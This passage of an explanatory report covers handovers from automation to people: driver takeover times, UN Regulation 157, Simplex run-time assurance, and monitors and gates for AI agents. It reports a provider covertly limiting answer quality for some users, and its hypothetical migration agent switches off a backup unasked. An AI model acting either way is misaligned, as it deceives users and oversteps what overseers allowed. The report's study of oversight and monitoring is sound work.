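With 7 seconds of warning instead of 5, drivers first braked about a second later, so the two extra seconds gave them only one more second to act. Even with 7 seconds, drivers returning from automation manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers with 5. Most of those who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first and could have hit a car in the blind spot. The manual groups were tiny, and those drivers had been watching the road, so the experiment measures the effect of looking away as much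 as the effect of automation, although the two occur together at Level 3, which lets drivers look away while the car drives itself.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. By comparing pairs of conditions within the same studies, Zhang and colleagues found these differences:

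| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available, not less | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and unoccupied | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound and vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers were a second faster on their next attempt, which suggests that even one practice run helps, but an owner's first real request may well come without any practice.

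Drivers also take longer when they are under no time pressure. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph with no emergency ahead. The drivers sometimes monitored the system and sometimes read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and a car at 70 mph covers about 800 metres in the longer time. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, estimates that having no time pressure adds a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing. The longest times therefore show how long drivers choose to take, and may overstate how long they need.

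The average is still not a safe guide. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that their analysis of 129 studies used group averages, while collisions come from the slowest individuals. Gold and colleagues measured steering times after a 7-second warning and found an average of 3.65 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.33. If such times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 2% of drivers would take longer than 7 seconds. That figure is rough because the group had 13 drivers, but a failure in one request out of 50 would be far too common for a safety system.

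A short warning can also create a hazard. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) quotes Eriksson's concern that a 7-second warning in ordinary traffic could make drivers swerve or brake harshly. Designers who base warning times on emergency experiments may therefore rush drivers through handovers that could have been calm.

Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, which took an average of 1.14 seconds. They were probably this fast largely because the test drivers were already watching the road, so the average is a poor guide to how quickly a Level 3 owner would take over.

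### From hands on the wheel to steady steering

Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers measure takeover time in two ways. Some measure until the driver is physically ready, for example with hands on the wheel. Others measure until the first conscious input, usually more than 2° of steering or 10% of brake travel. Drivers become physically ready in about the same time in easy and difficult scenarios, perhaps because the response is close to a reflex. Physical readiness is therefore weak evidence that the driver has understood what is happening on the road.

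Kuehn and colleagues measured several stages in a simulator with 60 drivers aged 20 to 76. Some drove by hand, some monitored the automation, and others read or played Tetris on a tablet. The table gives the times by which 90% of the most distracted drivers had completed each stage.

| Stage | Seconds after the request |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3 to 4 |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6 to 7 |
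| Switch off the automation | 7 to 8 |
| Look at a mirror and the speedometer | 12 to 15 |

So a driver could switch off the automation several seconds before checking what was behind the car. People driving by hand also took time to look at their mirrors after the same warning, so automation accounts for only part of the delay. Compared with these manual drivers, the distracted drivers were up to 5 seconds later, and even those who had been monitoring the road reacted more slowly.

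According to DEKRA's *Great need for research into human takeover from automated driving*, people in the German vehicle inspection company's test took 5.1 seconds on average to get their hands on the wheel, and four never tried to take control.

Drivers take even longer to steer steadily. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed 37 drivers in the University of Leeds simulator. The automation switched off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both cases drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane, although they steered more steadily when the handover was predictable.

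This figure measures a milder problem than the takeover times do. A car that wanders slightly within its lane for half a minute is not about to crash, but its driver has less attention to spare if something else goes wrong. For the driver to be fully in control before reaching a hazard, the car would need to request a takeover at least half a minute ahead, and sensors can rarely detect a sudden obstacle that early.

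### When a Level 2 system lets go

A Level 2 system may not request a takeover, because the driver should already be watching. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. They analyzed 6,206 after removing intentional turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system disengaged.

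Wang and Zhou measured danger by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed:

TTC = d / v

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. If nobody brakes, after one second the gap is 15 metres and the TTC is 3 seconds. Wang and Zhou found 2,031 cases in which the gap was closing when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the lowest TTC was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average TTC reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement.

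The handovers may not have caused the danger, because drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing, and it keeps closing until the brakes take effect. The recordings also came from cars fitted with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system whose users may not be typical. Still, the result shows that the riskiest moment often comes after the system has switched off, when a simple log would record the car as under manual control.

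In 2022 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, struck emergency or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene ahead for an average of about 8 seconds before impact.

Drivers cannot respond to a handover in less than one second, since even the fastest groups in Gold's experiment took about two seconds to brake. The 8 seconds of visibility support Tesla's position that an attentive driver could have acted, but also show how poorly these drivers were monitoring. Counting only crashes in which the automation was still engaged at impact would miss those in which it disengaged just before. NHTSA has therefore required companies since 2021 to report certain crashes if the system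 was in use in the 30 seconds before the crash.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at Level 3 without continuous supervision. It entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations (2020) treaty record. The regulation's term for a takeover request is "transition demand". Its introduction, as reproduced by the car industry information service MarkLines, requires an active system to manage all situations, including failures. The driver can override the system at any time.

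The original text sets out the following sequence:

1. If the car knows that it will reach a limit, such as the end of a motorway, it asks early enough to be able to stop before that point. If the limit is unexpected, it asks as soon as it detects the problem.
2. Built-in screens that the driver has been using for other activities switch off immediately.
3. The warning becomes stronger within 4 seconds.
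4. The car continues to drive. If the driver has not taken over, it starts a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request.
5. In this manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows down, normally by no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

The car may start the manoeuvre immediately if it has a severe failure. If the driver takes hold of the wheel, the system must confirm that they are attentive before the automation ends, for example by checking that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This is a sensible response to the gap that Kuehn and colleagues found between having hands on the wheel and being aware of the situation, although a glance at the road is weak evidence that the driver understands what is happening there.

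The regulation originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, which in practice confined them to traffic jams. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021) lists amendments, effective 4 January 2023, that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk manoeuvres. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², a total of more than half a kilometre.

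The gap to the car ahead is much shorter. In the regulation's formula, reproduced by Lexploria, the minimum following distance is speed multiplied by a time gap, so a gap of 2 seconds at 130 km/h is 72 metres. The car therefore has to handle anything that happens during the request, with an emergency manoeuvre if necessary. In Gold's simulator, the car would not have avoided the obstacle by itself, so a driver who took 15 seconds would have crashed. Under Regulation 157, the same delay should only make the car start to slow down.

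The rules were still changing in 2026. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, sent a package of amendments, including changes to Regulation 157, for a vote in June. The UN has also been drafting a broader regulation for other kinds of automated driving systems.

Few Level 3 cars have reached customers. Honda leased 100 in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022. There is therefore little evidence of how ordinary owners respond to a transition demand, so researchers have to rely on simulator studies.

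### The car and the cockpit compared

| | Airliner after a reversion | Level 2 car | Level 3 car under Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before control returns | Usually none | Often none | At least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop, unless it has a severe failure |
| Time before harm | Often tens of seconds or more in cruise, but only seconds near the ground | Sometimes less than one second | Long enough to stop, if the car detects its limit in time |
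| People on watch | Two pilots | One driver, who may have stopped watching | Nobody until the request |
| Training | Training on the aircraft type and regular simulator sessions | An ordinary driving licence | An ordinary driving licence |
| What still works after handover | Flight controls, with fewer protections and sometimes different handling | Normal steering and brakes, and often automatic emergency braking | Normal steering and brakes, and often automatic emergency braking |
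| If nobody responds | The aircraft may fly on for a time but cannot land in this state | Some cars slow down and stop, while others simply switch off | The car stops with its hazard lights on |

Pilots have more time to take over than drivers do. On Air France 447, 46 seconds passed between the autopilot disconnecting and the start of the continuous stall warning. A car at 130 km/h would travel 1.7 kilometres in that time and could hit something at many points along the way. An aircraft in cruise rarely has anything solid near it, and two pilots share the work.

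The driver, however, gets back a car they already know how to drive, whereas a pilot in alternate 2 or direct law has to adjust to different handling. The driver's problem is the traffic, which may have changed completely since they last looked. A display showing which lanes are free would therefore help the driver more than practice in car control.

The car's greatest advantage is that it can usually stop, which an airliner in flight cannot do. A car stopped in a motorway lane is in danger from the traffic behind it, but it no longer needs anyone to control it.

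### Could the car do without the driver?

The requirements of Regulation 157 are a good argument for removing the human fallback. A car that complies must already cope when the driver does not respond, so safety does not depend on the driver as long as the car detects when it has reached its limit. A driver who hurriedly interrupts a controlled stop before understanding the traffic can make matters worse. Airlines can also select and train their pilots, while carmakers have to accept almost anyone with a licence, including people who respond slowly or not at all.

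Liang and colleagues would keep the driver and adjust the warning to the person and the situation:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

An average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and a buffer of 6.00 seconds, both calculated from ten earlier studies, give a total of 8.65 seconds. A car could give more time to someone holding a tablet in heavy traffic and less to someone already looking at the road. This should improve ordinary handovers, but the car must predict the driver's response before it issues the request, and the drivers most at risk are those whose delay it underestimates. Giving everyone a very long warning could also fail, because drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm and ignore it.

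The main objection to removing the driver is that a car can only replace a person in situations it recognises. If its sensors miss a stationary lorry, it will neither request a takeover nor start a minimal risk manoeuvre, but an attentive driver can still see the lorry. In the takeovers recorded by Wang and Zhou, drivers often acted before the system disengaged, though the records do not show how many of those actions prevented a crash. Removing the driver from a Level 2 car without improving its ability to detect hazards would therefore make it more dangerous.

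Stopping can also be the wrong response, or the car can carry it out badly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. A human driver would probably have realised that someone might be under the car.

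Level 4 designers answer that they can restrict their cars to roads and weather in which they have tested both driving and stopping. This is reasonable, but it limits where the car can go. A private car that leaves the motorway for a road outside those limits must either hand over to a driver or end the journey there.

Drivers are well suited to this last kind of handover. The car can request a takeover a minute or more before the exit, give them time to check the mirrors, and stop somewhere safe if they don't respond. For a sudden hazard a few seconds ahead, measured takeover times give little reason to rely on a driver who was looking elsewhere, so a car that lets its driver look away should be able to handle that hazard alone.

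## How can a simple fallback stand behind a learned system?

It is hard to show that a learned system, such as a neural network that drives a car, is reliable, because its behaviour comes from training data and not from rules that engineers wrote and can check. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes that complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. Run-time assurance lets engineers use such a system anyway. The learned controller drives or flies the vehicle while a monitor tracks its state, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the vehicle reaches a state from which it can't recover.

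Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) and gave the Boeing 777 as one example. According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), Boeing developed a sophisticated normal controller for the 777 and based the secondary one on the 747's control laws, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable.

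The 777 is a better example of the simple backup than of the monitor, because it changes to secondary mode after a failure, whereas the switch in Sha's design depends on where the vehicle is heading. Envelope protection is closer to Sha's monitor. In Airbus's normal law, the pilot is the controller that nobody can verify, and the computers intervene near the limit of the envelope. Sha's own example of a person in this role is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine, using a pump that has to stay safe whatever the patient does.

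### Simple or merely different

Sha argues that making programs different, as Airbus does, can be a poor investment by itself, because each extra version takes effort away from the others. Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* summarise his model. If a program has complexity C and its developers put in effort E, the chance that it works correctly for a given time is

R = e^(−C/E)

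in units that make the other constants equal 1. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program has a 90% chance of working. If three teams share the same effort and the computers take a majority vote, each program has a 74% chance and the majority an 83% chance. A fallback with a tenth of the complexity and a third of the effort has a 97% chance.

Splitting the effort among three programs that vote gives higher reliability than a single program when the total effort is large enough. With E = 100, the vote reaches 99.7% and the single program 99.0%. The formula is only a convenient assumption, and it treats the three programs' errors as independent. Still, it supports making a fallback simple as well as different from the main system, as Airbus did with its secondary computers.

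### The switching condition

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switch as a choice between two commands. In simplified notation, the command u that reaches the vehicle is

u = u_c if f(x, u_c) is in R, and u = u_b otherwise

Here x is the vehicle's state, such as its position and speed, u_c is the complex controller's command, and u_b is the simple controller's. The function f predicts the state one step later if the vehicle carries out u_c, and R is now the recovery region, the set of states from which the simple controller can still keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle carries out the complex controller's command only if the simple controller could still keep it safe one step later, so the monitor does not have to assess whether the command is good.

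The recovery region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car one metre from a wall at 72 km/h is undamaged, but its brakes can't save it. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, its brakes slow it at a rate a, and t seconds pass between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking. The car covers vt during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking, so the fallback must take over while the distance d still satisfies

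d > vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with braking at 5 m/s² and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. If the switch comes at 45 metres, the car hits the obstacle at 25 km/h. A switch at 50 metres is also too late if one of the assumptions is wrong:

| What differs | Distance needed | Speed at the obstacle after a switch at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 m | 0 |
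| The complex controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 m | 29 km/h |
| The delay is 1 second | 60 m | 36 km/h |
| The road is wet and the car brakes at only 2.5 m/s² | 90 m | 51 km/h |

The second row matters most for a learned controller. The formula assumes the car holds its speed during the delay, but a designer who does not trust the controller should assume it does the worst it can.

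A large safety margin also limits the car's speed. If the sensors have a range of 60 metres, the exact rule allows up to 80 km/h, while a rule that doubles the required distance allows only 54 km/h. A monitor with this margin would also brake for hazards that the complex controller would have handled, and each unnecessary stop exposes the car to the traffic behind it.

The recovery region of an aircraft is harder to find because it involves more variables. In Sha's method, engineers look for a function of the aircraft's state that keeps decreasing while the simple controller is flying the aircraft. The states where this function is below a chosen value form an ellipsoid, and an aircraft that starts inside it stays inside. Engineers choose the largest ellipsoid that fits within the aircraft's limits. Another method simulates the fallback manoeuvre repeatedly during the flight. The aircraft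 can still recover if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a known safe condition.

### Tests in aircraft and cars

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives this maneuver as an example of a simple safety controller. The complex controller it backs up is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness under high g.

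Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler version on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It blends the two commands instead of switching between them:

u = (1 − λ) u_pilot + λ u_backup

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and reaches 1 at the limit. The fallback was a level 180° turn. In 14 tests over five flights, the system enforced limits on altitude, load factor and position, including when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

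The aircraft never crossed its altitude limits or the boundary of its airspace. The team counts all 14 tests as successes, although the load factor exceeded its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model assumed. The system also began to act well above the altitude floor.

The aircraft bobbed up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude limits. For example, if the pilot commands 0.2 g and the fallback commands 1.5 g, a λ of 0.9 gives 1.37 g, and the aircraft pulls up. As it moves away from the floor, λ might fall to 0.5, which lowers the blend to 0.85 g, and the aircraft starts to sink again. A stronger fallback would reduce this motion but leave the pilot with less control.

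In these flights, the monitor supervised a human pilot rather than a learned controller. Since the monitor uses only the pilot's commands and the aircraft's state, much of the result should carry over. But a neural network could send stranger or faster commands than a test pilot, and the simplified model might then be less accurate.

NASA's experience with learned flight controls shows why a fallback is attractive. From 2006 to 2008, NASA flew a neural network that adapted an aircraft's controls during flight, and compared performance with and without the network. According to *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026), the programme revealed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. NASA's next project, from 2009, placed more emphasis on verification.

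More recent work combines learned controllers with run-time assurance, but often in less demanding settings than a crewed aircraft at its limits. Singletary and colleagues cite successful work on taxiing with a neural network. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) cites research on satellite docking with controllers that learn by trial and error. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) cites a 2025 analysis of how long such controllers and their monitors take to run on a space processor. Computing time is part of the delay t, so a slow processor shrinks the recovery region.

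The chip maker NVIDIA describes a similar pairing in a car, the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a conventional safety system runs in parallel with an AI driving system. This supplier's account describes the design but does not show how well the fallback works on the road.

### What aviation rules propose

In aviation, less trusted software can already send commands to more trusted software. Sha notes that a flight guidance system, which is too complex for the highest certification level, can command an autopilot certified at that level.

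ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turns run-time assurance into an industry standard, written mainly for uncrewed aircraft. The complex function, which may use machine learning, does not need the usual proof of quality. Everything around it does:

- An input manager checks the incoming data, partly by comparing independent measurements with each other.
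- A safety monitor decides when to intervene, using a threshold derived from the limits that the aircraft must not exceed.
- A switch passes on the command that the monitor selects.
- One or more recovery functions keep the aircraft safe after the switch.

The standard defines any violation of the limits as a system failure. The small load-factor overshoots on the F-16 would therefore be failures unless the designers had placed the true limit further out. Under the standard, developers can also update the complex function after certification with less new paperwork, which suits a network that they retrain.

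The method lets the safety argument rest on parts that engineers can check. Suppose a learned controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 flight hours. To keep catastrophic outcomes below one in a billion hours, the monitor and fallback must fail in fewer than one in a million of these errors. This failure rate is demanding, but it is easier to justify for a small, simple program than for a neural network. The calculation holds only if whatever caused the network's error does not also disable the fallback.

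EASA asks for more evidence about the learned system itself. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning dates from March 2024 (Waller, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The proposal covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work with them (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation.

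In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA lists the evidence it expects, including robustness tests, performance monitoring, control of the training data and a clear link to the aircraft's safety assessment. The learned system must work safely within a declared operational domain, the range of conditions its developers designed it for.

The industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for developing machine-learning systems for aircraft. In August 2025, their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind the satellite docking work, is due in June 2027. Developers of learned flight controllers will therefore probably wait longest for guidance, which makes run-time assurance more useful to them in the meantime.

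### Three things the method needs

The monitor must measure the state accurately. A monitor that used the same false air data as the B-2's flight computers at Guam would have been just as wrong. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) addresses this problem in a laboratory where model cars had been colliding. After a redesign, the camera system located the cars correctly at least 99% of the time. It also reported how confident it was, so the cars could stop when their positions were uncertain, which aircraft in flight cannot do.

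Engineers must also know which states are safe. A monitor that only prevents collisions can still let an aircraft run out of fuel. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the check to whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. This makes the set of safe states more useful but harder to calculate, because it depends on the whole route ahead.

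A simple fallback works only if a simple controller can do the required task. A level turn can keep an F-16 away from a boundary, but it cannot land the aircraft. The fallback for an aircraft as unstable as the X-29 cannot be very simple.

### Why text, code and advice are different

Sha's example of sorting a list shows that some software meets all these conditions. An unverified program sorts the list quickly, and a monitor checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, finds such simple monitors attractive but points out that they are limited as specifications, since a program that returned an empty list, for instance, would pass a check of order alone. Sha closes this gap by allowing the fast program to rearrange items but not to add, delete or change them.

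Most requests to a language model, an AI system that produces text, have no such definition of a correct answer. Tests can show that code works for certain inputs, but not that it does what the user wanted or is free of security holes. For advice, the relevant state includes the reader's circumstances and next actions, which the model cannot measure. The model can always refuse, which is a simple fallback. Refusing prevents harmful advice but does not help a person who needed an answer, and the monitor still has to recognise when to refuse.

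Language model agents, which act through software tools, raise the same difficulty. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the use of Simplex for agents an open question, because their failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored instructions rather than broken hardware. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that no single layer of checks can certify a property that depends on information available only later. The car in the earlier example is easier to protect because its speed, distance and braking rate are known when the monitor has to decide.

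Several projects keep the separation between an untrusted system and an independent check, but with weaker guarantees:

- In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether it is admissible and explains the first test it failed. It is a benchmark and does not control a plant.
- *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate that assesses an agent's changes to cloud computing systems before they take effect. The gate strictly enforces the approval procedure, but its judgement of whether a change is sensible remains probabilistic.
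- *GURU* (2026) restricts the problem to engineering tasks for which a validated solver exists. A rules engine chooses between the learned agents and the solver.

GURU's approach is the closest to Simplex because it has a real fallback, but it works only where someone has written a reliable conventional program. A probabilistic gate covers more tasks but lets some errors through. If an agent proposes 10,000 changes, 100 of them harmful, and the gate catches 95% of the harmful ones, five still take effect. The number could be higher if the gate uses a language model similar to the agent's, because it may make the same mistakes.

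The monitor in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) checks each event against a set of safety properties. When the agent violates one, the monitor can pause the agent, undo its actions or refer the case to someone else. Undoing an action is a good substitute for a recovery manoeuvre because it returns the system to an earlier working state. But an agent cannot take back a message that someone has read, or restore a file after deleting the only copy. The monitor has to check such actions before the agent takes them.

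## What does this suggest for AI systems that hand work back to people?

When an agent is about to delete the only copy of a file, the simplest check is to ask the person who set the task. AI systems also hand work back when a model refers the cases where its confidence is lowest to a person, or when a service switches to a less capable model, which leaves the person with weaker help. Most of these handovers happen at a desk, where stopping for an hour usually does no harm.

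### Agents that stop to ask

Some of the most detailed figures come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, and about a million actions by agents that other companies built on Claude models. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*, the agent by default needs permission to run commands, edit files or read files outside its starting folder, and the user can stop it at any time.

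Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. By January 2026, the longest one in 1,000 stretches lasted more than 45 minutes, nearly double the figure for the previous autumn. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask questions more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it.

| Common reasons for stopping | Share of stops |
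|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Stops for missing access are the most like a lost sensor, because the agent cannot reach something it needs. Many of the others are ordinary questions about what the user wants. Claude sorted the stops into these categories, and Anthropic cautions that it may not be stopping at the right moments. The figures show that the agent asks more when the work is harder, but a safety engineer would want to know how often it carried on when it should have asked, which they do not show.

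Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let the agent act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions users do so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks this shows they are still watching, which is plausible, though it acknowledges that they may also be attempting harder tasks. Across other companies' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

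OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Of those that the company's agents completed successfully in the previous six months, over half involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge success and counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish. An intervention may be a correction from a researcher who was watching, so it does not necessarily mean that the agent had given up. The figure also leaves out tasks that failed despite an intervention.

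By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Someone who receives a question from one agent may therefore be busy with another agent, and may lack the up-to-date understanding of the work that Bainbridge thought an operator needs.

### Models that pass on uncertain cases

A bank's model might decide most loan applications and pass the rest to an officer. Suppose the model is right with probability p, a wrong decision costs L, a person's review costs h, and the person is wrong with probability q. Passing the case on is worthwhile if

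(1 − p) L > h + qL, or p < 1 − q − h/L

If an error costs £1,000, a review costs £20 and the officer is wrong in 3% of cases, the model should hand over every case in which its confidence is below 95%. But the cases it hands over are likely to be harder than average. If officers get 20% of those wrong, the threshold drops to 78%, and handing over a case in which the model's confidence is 90% makes the expected result worse.

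The rule also depends on the model's confidence being accurate. A model that reports 99% confidence in answers that are right only 80% of the time will keep them all instead of handing any to a person. The Qantas air data unit, which labelled false values as valid, had the same fault.

### Does the user know that a lesser model answered?

Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June 2026, runs automated safety checks on every request. When the checks flag a request, such as one about building hacking tools, an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer instead. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, much as an A330 can stay in alternate law after the ice has cleared. If the user has turned off automatic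 switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar notices for two later models.

This is good practice, but a model's name only helps people who know what that model does worse, just as "ALTN LAW" only helps pilots who know what the aircraft no longer does in alternate law.

One of Fable 5's restrictions, on requests about developing the most advanced language models, was at first "not visible to the user", as Anthropic's safety document put it (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The model still answered, but Anthropic had limited how effective the answer could be. After researchers protested, the company apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

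Anthropic said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build, while an invisible one could be narrower and ready sooner. Its statement is reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). But users could hardly have detected the restriction from the answers, since Anthropic expected it to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. If 1% of ordinary answers are poor anyway, only about 3% of poor answers would come from the restriction, and users would have no way to tell which.

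A notice can also fail to reach the user. Someone who suspected a switch in the code editor Cursor asked about it on the company's forum. The reply, in *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, was that the editor still showed Fable 5 and only the usage breakdown showed the other model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes a test of long agent tasks in which Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, and the switch appeared in a separate log, not in the response. According to Anthropic's billing guide, developers who build on the model have to request automatic switching, and the response then includes a note about the switch. The developers decide whether to show that note to their own customers.

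OpenAI's practice varies too. Its *Cyber Safety* says the company sent suspicious requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At that point, only a test version of one tool displayed a notice, and the other tools were due to follow within days. Its *Luna Reserve in Codex and ChatGPT Work* describes a fallback mode in which some customers can continue with a smaller model after using up their normal allowance. Its *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that an ordinary chat may continue with another available model after a limit. It mentions a reset time but no label on the answers.

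| Service | Reason for the switch | How the user can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps | Flagged request | Notice and label on the answer |
| Fable 5 in another company's software | Flagged request | Note in the response, if the software displays it |
| Fable 5 in Cursor, at the time of the forum reply | Flagged request | Usage breakdown |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI introduced rerouting | Suspected hacking | Request logs, or a notice in the test version |
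| Luna Reserve | Usage limit | Notice or moon symbol |
| ChatGPT's thinking levels | Usage limit | Reset time, when available |

### An agent halfway through a migration

Suppose a company asks an agent to move one million customer records to a new database. The agent turns off the nightly backup to save time, then copies the records in batches of 1,000 and checks each address against an outside register. When it has copied everything, it is supposed to connect the company's website to the new database and delete the old one. After 600 batches, the register stops responding.

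If the agent just stops with an error message, batch 601 may be half written, and the backup stays off until somebody notices. The stabiliser of the A320 near Perpignan caused similar trouble because it stayed where the automatic trim had left it. Carrying on with guessed addresses would be worse, since the records would look complete.

The agent could instead step down according to what it can still check, as an aircraft does.

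| Step | When it applies | What the agent may do | What is left to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The register is gone, but the agent can confirm that copies match the originals | Copy records, mark their addresses as unchecked, and ask before anything it cannot undo | Approving the website change and the deletion |
| Draft only | The agent can no longer confirm that copies match | Write commands without running them | Checking and running the commands |
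| Safe stop | The agent cannot establish what it has already done, or nobody answers | Undo the unfinished batch, turn the backup on, give up its access and report | Deciding how to continue |

Losing the register affects only the address check, so the first step is enough here. The agent can copy the other 400 batches without asking, because the old database remains intact. It then has two questions for the person. An agent that asked before every batch would send 400 requests, and the person would soon approve them without reading. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would ask roughly eight questions per 1,000 actions.

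When the agent asks first, its work looks the same as before, just as alternate 1 feels like normal law. A person may approve the deletion believing that the agent has checked every address. The request should therefore include what the agent hasn't checked: "Delete the old database? 400,000 addresses in the new one are unchecked." Drafting is slower, but the change is obvious because a person has to run the commands.

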